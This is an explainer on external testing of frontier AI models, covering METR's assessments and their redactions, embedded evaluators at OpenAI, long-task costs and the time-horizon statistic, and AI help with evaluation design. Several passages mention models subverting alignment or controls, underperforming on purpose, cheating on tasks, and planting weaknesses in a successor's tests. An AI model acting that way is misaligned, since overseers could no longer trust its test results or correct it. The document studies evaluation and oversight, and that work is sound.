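| METR on AI-driven research at Anthropic | Much more internal information | Remove anything that was not public |
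| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models and training checkpoints, training data, monitoring records and staff | Request the removal of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |

METR (2026) was not paid for its work on Mythos 5.2. It found that the model was substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, and thought it was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. METR had reached these views by 23 September, and it refers readers who want its broader understanding to a later assessment based on far more internal evidence.

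Readers can't check much of that later assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose the redactions, and say which findings depended on the redacted evidence, so readers can see where the gaps are. But METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

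### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, the leaders of several frontier companies called for embedded evaluators, outside testers who work within a company with access similar to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing the final model is too late. The attack on Hugging Face arose much earlier in development, so a test just before release could not have caught it. Some of the worst risks come from models that a company is already using internally. Many risks also depend on the company's own controls, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. A tester can't see those controls by sending prompts. Apollo Research says evaluation awareness also limits late testing.

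Embedding testers would also help with elicitation. A tester who follows a model through training can adapt the scaffold as the model changes and ask the researchers who trained it about strange failures. With that access, METR would have had a much better chance of fixing o1's tool problems.

Access by itself does not make the results credible. More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), among them Steinhardt and Stella Biderman, the head of EleutherAI. They ask for the following:

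- Evaluators keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with frontier companies, and take no payment that depends on their findings.
- Each company brings in several organisations with different expertise and lets them say where they disagree.
- Evaluators can speak to the board without a filter and publish their evidence. Redactions are temporary and protect only interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
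- Evaluators have protection against retaliation, including lawsuits and the loss of their funding.
- Evaluators get the same access as the company's own highly privileged staff, with exceptions for customers' data.

The signatories regard embedding as an addition to other outside scrutiny and don't want it to replace broader access for independent researchers.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally. Apollo Research sent a team of six for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says the team will examine whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls. The team will look at whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can elicit it, whether it happens in internal use, and whether the model's reasoning would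 reveal it. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, set its own priorities within the agreed access, and carry out its own elicitation experiments.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and the choice of partners but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September. The agreements instead provide some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, depending on what each assessment needs. Mowshowitz also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

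The rules on conversations with staff illustrate the difficulty. Apollo Research can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo verifies it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. An employee's remark may be the quickest way to find a problem, but readers may learn only that some information is missing.

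Goodfire's role is further from independent testing. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to make models safer, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. The work may well be useful, but it gives outsiders weak evidence about whether OpenAI's models are safe. The signatories' condition about other business relationships is meant to keep contract work separate from independent testing.

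Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) itself warns that embedding may not achieve much if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in decisions. It proposes that evaluators test specific safety claims made by the developer and report publicly on each one. Evaluators can try to disprove a claim such as "training did not reward subversion", whereas a general invitation to look around could produce six months of observations that don't settle whether to release the model.

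Embedded testers also have a reason to soften their criticism, because they will want to be invited back. Apollo Research had worked with OpenAI on training methods against scheming before it agreed to assess OpenAI's models. That experience helps Apollo Research know where to look, but the models it assesses may have been shaped partly by its own advice. A second organisation without that history could check the same claim.

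### Why long tasks are running out

Even with full access, testers need tasks hard enough to show where a model fails. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's January 2026 suite would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those. It had also removed 15 tasks and revised 53, generally because the instructions were confusing, agents could easily cheat, or the scoring had errors.

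Adding easy tasks would not help. In the logistic curve behind the time horizon, the information that one run gives about the logarithm of the horizon is

$$I = \beta^2 p(1-p)$$

Here *p* is again the agent's chance of success and *β* the steepness of the curve. Information is highest when *p* is one half. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 98% of the time on the 82 tasks that take people under four minutes. At that rate, all 82 together provide about as much information as six tasks on which it succeeds half the time, so even a large suite can contain very little that helps to measure a strong model.

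Long tasks are expensive mainly because skilled people must be paid to attempt them. Suppose METR wants three successful human attempts at a 40-hour task and half of all attempts fail. It would need about six attempts, or 240 hours of work. At $100 an hour, that is $24,000 for one task and $720,000 for thirty. METR's incomplete set of human completion times for its existing software and research tasks had already taken several researcher-years to collect.

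Besides money, testers need people who can do the task. Fewer people can as tasks get longer and harder, and those who can usually have jobs. Work that takes more than two days also usually depends on colleagues, changing requirements and what the worker already knows about the project. Removing these makes the task easier to score but less like the job. A task may also become too easy for models before it is finished. In MirrorCode, a set of tasks built by METR and Epoch AI, agents rebuild existing programs. Models had partly mastered it by the time development ended. Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, a task Epoch AI believed would take an engineer weeks.

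METR therefore relied mostly on estimated human times in its November update. Estimates save money but introduce errors. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. Testers could calibrate AI judges to estimate how long a task would take, or use records of real work, but some of the resulting measures would not be in hours.

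Longer tasks still leave out much of what people do at work. The November update includes open-ended tasks that call for judgement, and OpenAI reported the same week that its models did worse on tasks from its own employees than on METR's original tasks, which are easier to check. Faisal cites estimates by the author Ramez Naam, based on internal data published by OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Naam put the real-world horizon at an 80% success rate at about nine minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI. Extrapolating from METR's chart gave roughly five hours for Google and eleven for OpenAI, which is 33 and 41 times as long.

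People disagree about what this gap means. The model may be capable of some of the tasks it fails for employees, since an employee in a hurry writes a worse prompt than an elicitation team and seldom tries again with a better scaffold. The types of work also differ. To separate these causes, researchers could give an elicitation team a sample of the employees' failed tasks and count how many it can get the model to complete.

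### Can AI do the work?

Testers already use AI for much of the programming and reading. AI wrote practically all the code for ErnestScribbler's reanalysis. METR used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning, which helped METR judge that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. Such work suits current models because a person can run the code or check a sample of what the AI flagged.

Designing a good evaluation is harder. In its November update, METR asked models to design evaluations that it could use in its own research, and its staff scored them. Faisal reports that none was good enough to use. Claude Opus 5.5 still reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar". If both findings are right, the bar must be lower than METR's standard for the evaluations it runs.

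Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. That task resembles grading without an answer key, which is a large part of a tester's job. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed METR's move towards more creative evaluations and was not surprised by the results. METR had few tasks of this kind, and its researcher Matt Putz expects trends on them to remain hard to establish. Still, the models went from clearly below people to borderline within a year, so their current weakness may not be permanent.

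In METR's test of Mythos 5 on an open-ended research task, the model made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. Evaluation designers have to make the same kinds of choices, so these seem to be the difficult part. A model that writes a flawless harness around the wrong measure will save the team very little time, because someone still has to notice the mistake.

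Teams can find out how far to trust an AI reviewer by planting faults in a harness for it to find. If the reviewer finds 18 of 20, including the cut-off error message and the scorer that accepts an empty attempt, it can probably take over much of the routine checking. It may still miss a kind of fault that nobody thought to plant. AI models also have a conflict of interest that human testers don't. A model that helps design a test for its successor could leave a weakness in it, by accident or on purpose, so it is safer to have both a person and a model from another developer review the design.

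### Does better elicitation speed up AI?

A better way to bring out a model's abilities also makes the model more useful. Critics argue that testers who elicit well and publish their methods are therefore doing product development that every AI company can copy, but that poor elicitation creates false confidence that a model is safe.

One reply is that testers add too little to matter. Developers and companies that sell agents have far more staff and a strong commercial reason to find the same improvements. METR's work on GPT-4 raised its success rate by 8 percentage points, which was within the margin of error, while OpenAI's post-training had added 26. On this view, a company would gain more by waiting six months for the next model than by copying METR's scaffold.

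This reply is fairly convincing for general software work, but it implies that if the testers' methods add too little to speed up progress, they also add little to the safety estimate. The two effects can differ on tasks that developers have not trained their models to do. Better elicitation on those tasks might reveal a large hidden ability but have almost no commercial value to a company selling a coding assistant. Those tasks include many of the dangerous ones, so the main worry about publishing the method would be misuse. Some discoveries are also easy for anyone to copy. In the hidden-judge experiment, adding the sentence about the task being learnable roughly tripled GPT-5.5's score.

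Testers can publish the size of a gain while keeping the method private. For example, they could report that a new scaffold raised the success rate on a hacking test from 20% to 45% and cost $50 per attempt, but share the scaffold only with the developer and a government institute. Decision-makers would still learn how wrong the earlier score was, but other testers might keep underestimating similar models because they wouldn't know the technique.

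Developers can also use the need for secrecy as an excuse to hide unwelcome results. Anthropic said its redactions in METR's assessment were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is the capabilities objection, raised by a company about an assessment of itself. The redactions may be entirely justified, but readers can't tell whether they hide useful trade secrets or embarrassing facts. METR had seen the evidence and could at least describe the redactions that mattered to its conclusions.

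The tasks need protection as well as the methods. A long task with a reliable scorer is good material for reinforcement learning, so a developer that obtained METR's hardest tasks could train on them. This would improve the model and make its scores on those tasks unreliable. Keeping the tasks private reduces both problems.

Timing matters most for models whose weights the developer plans to publish. If testers find a powerful elicitation method before release, the developer can still change its plans. After release, publishing the method helps anyone who has downloaded the weights.
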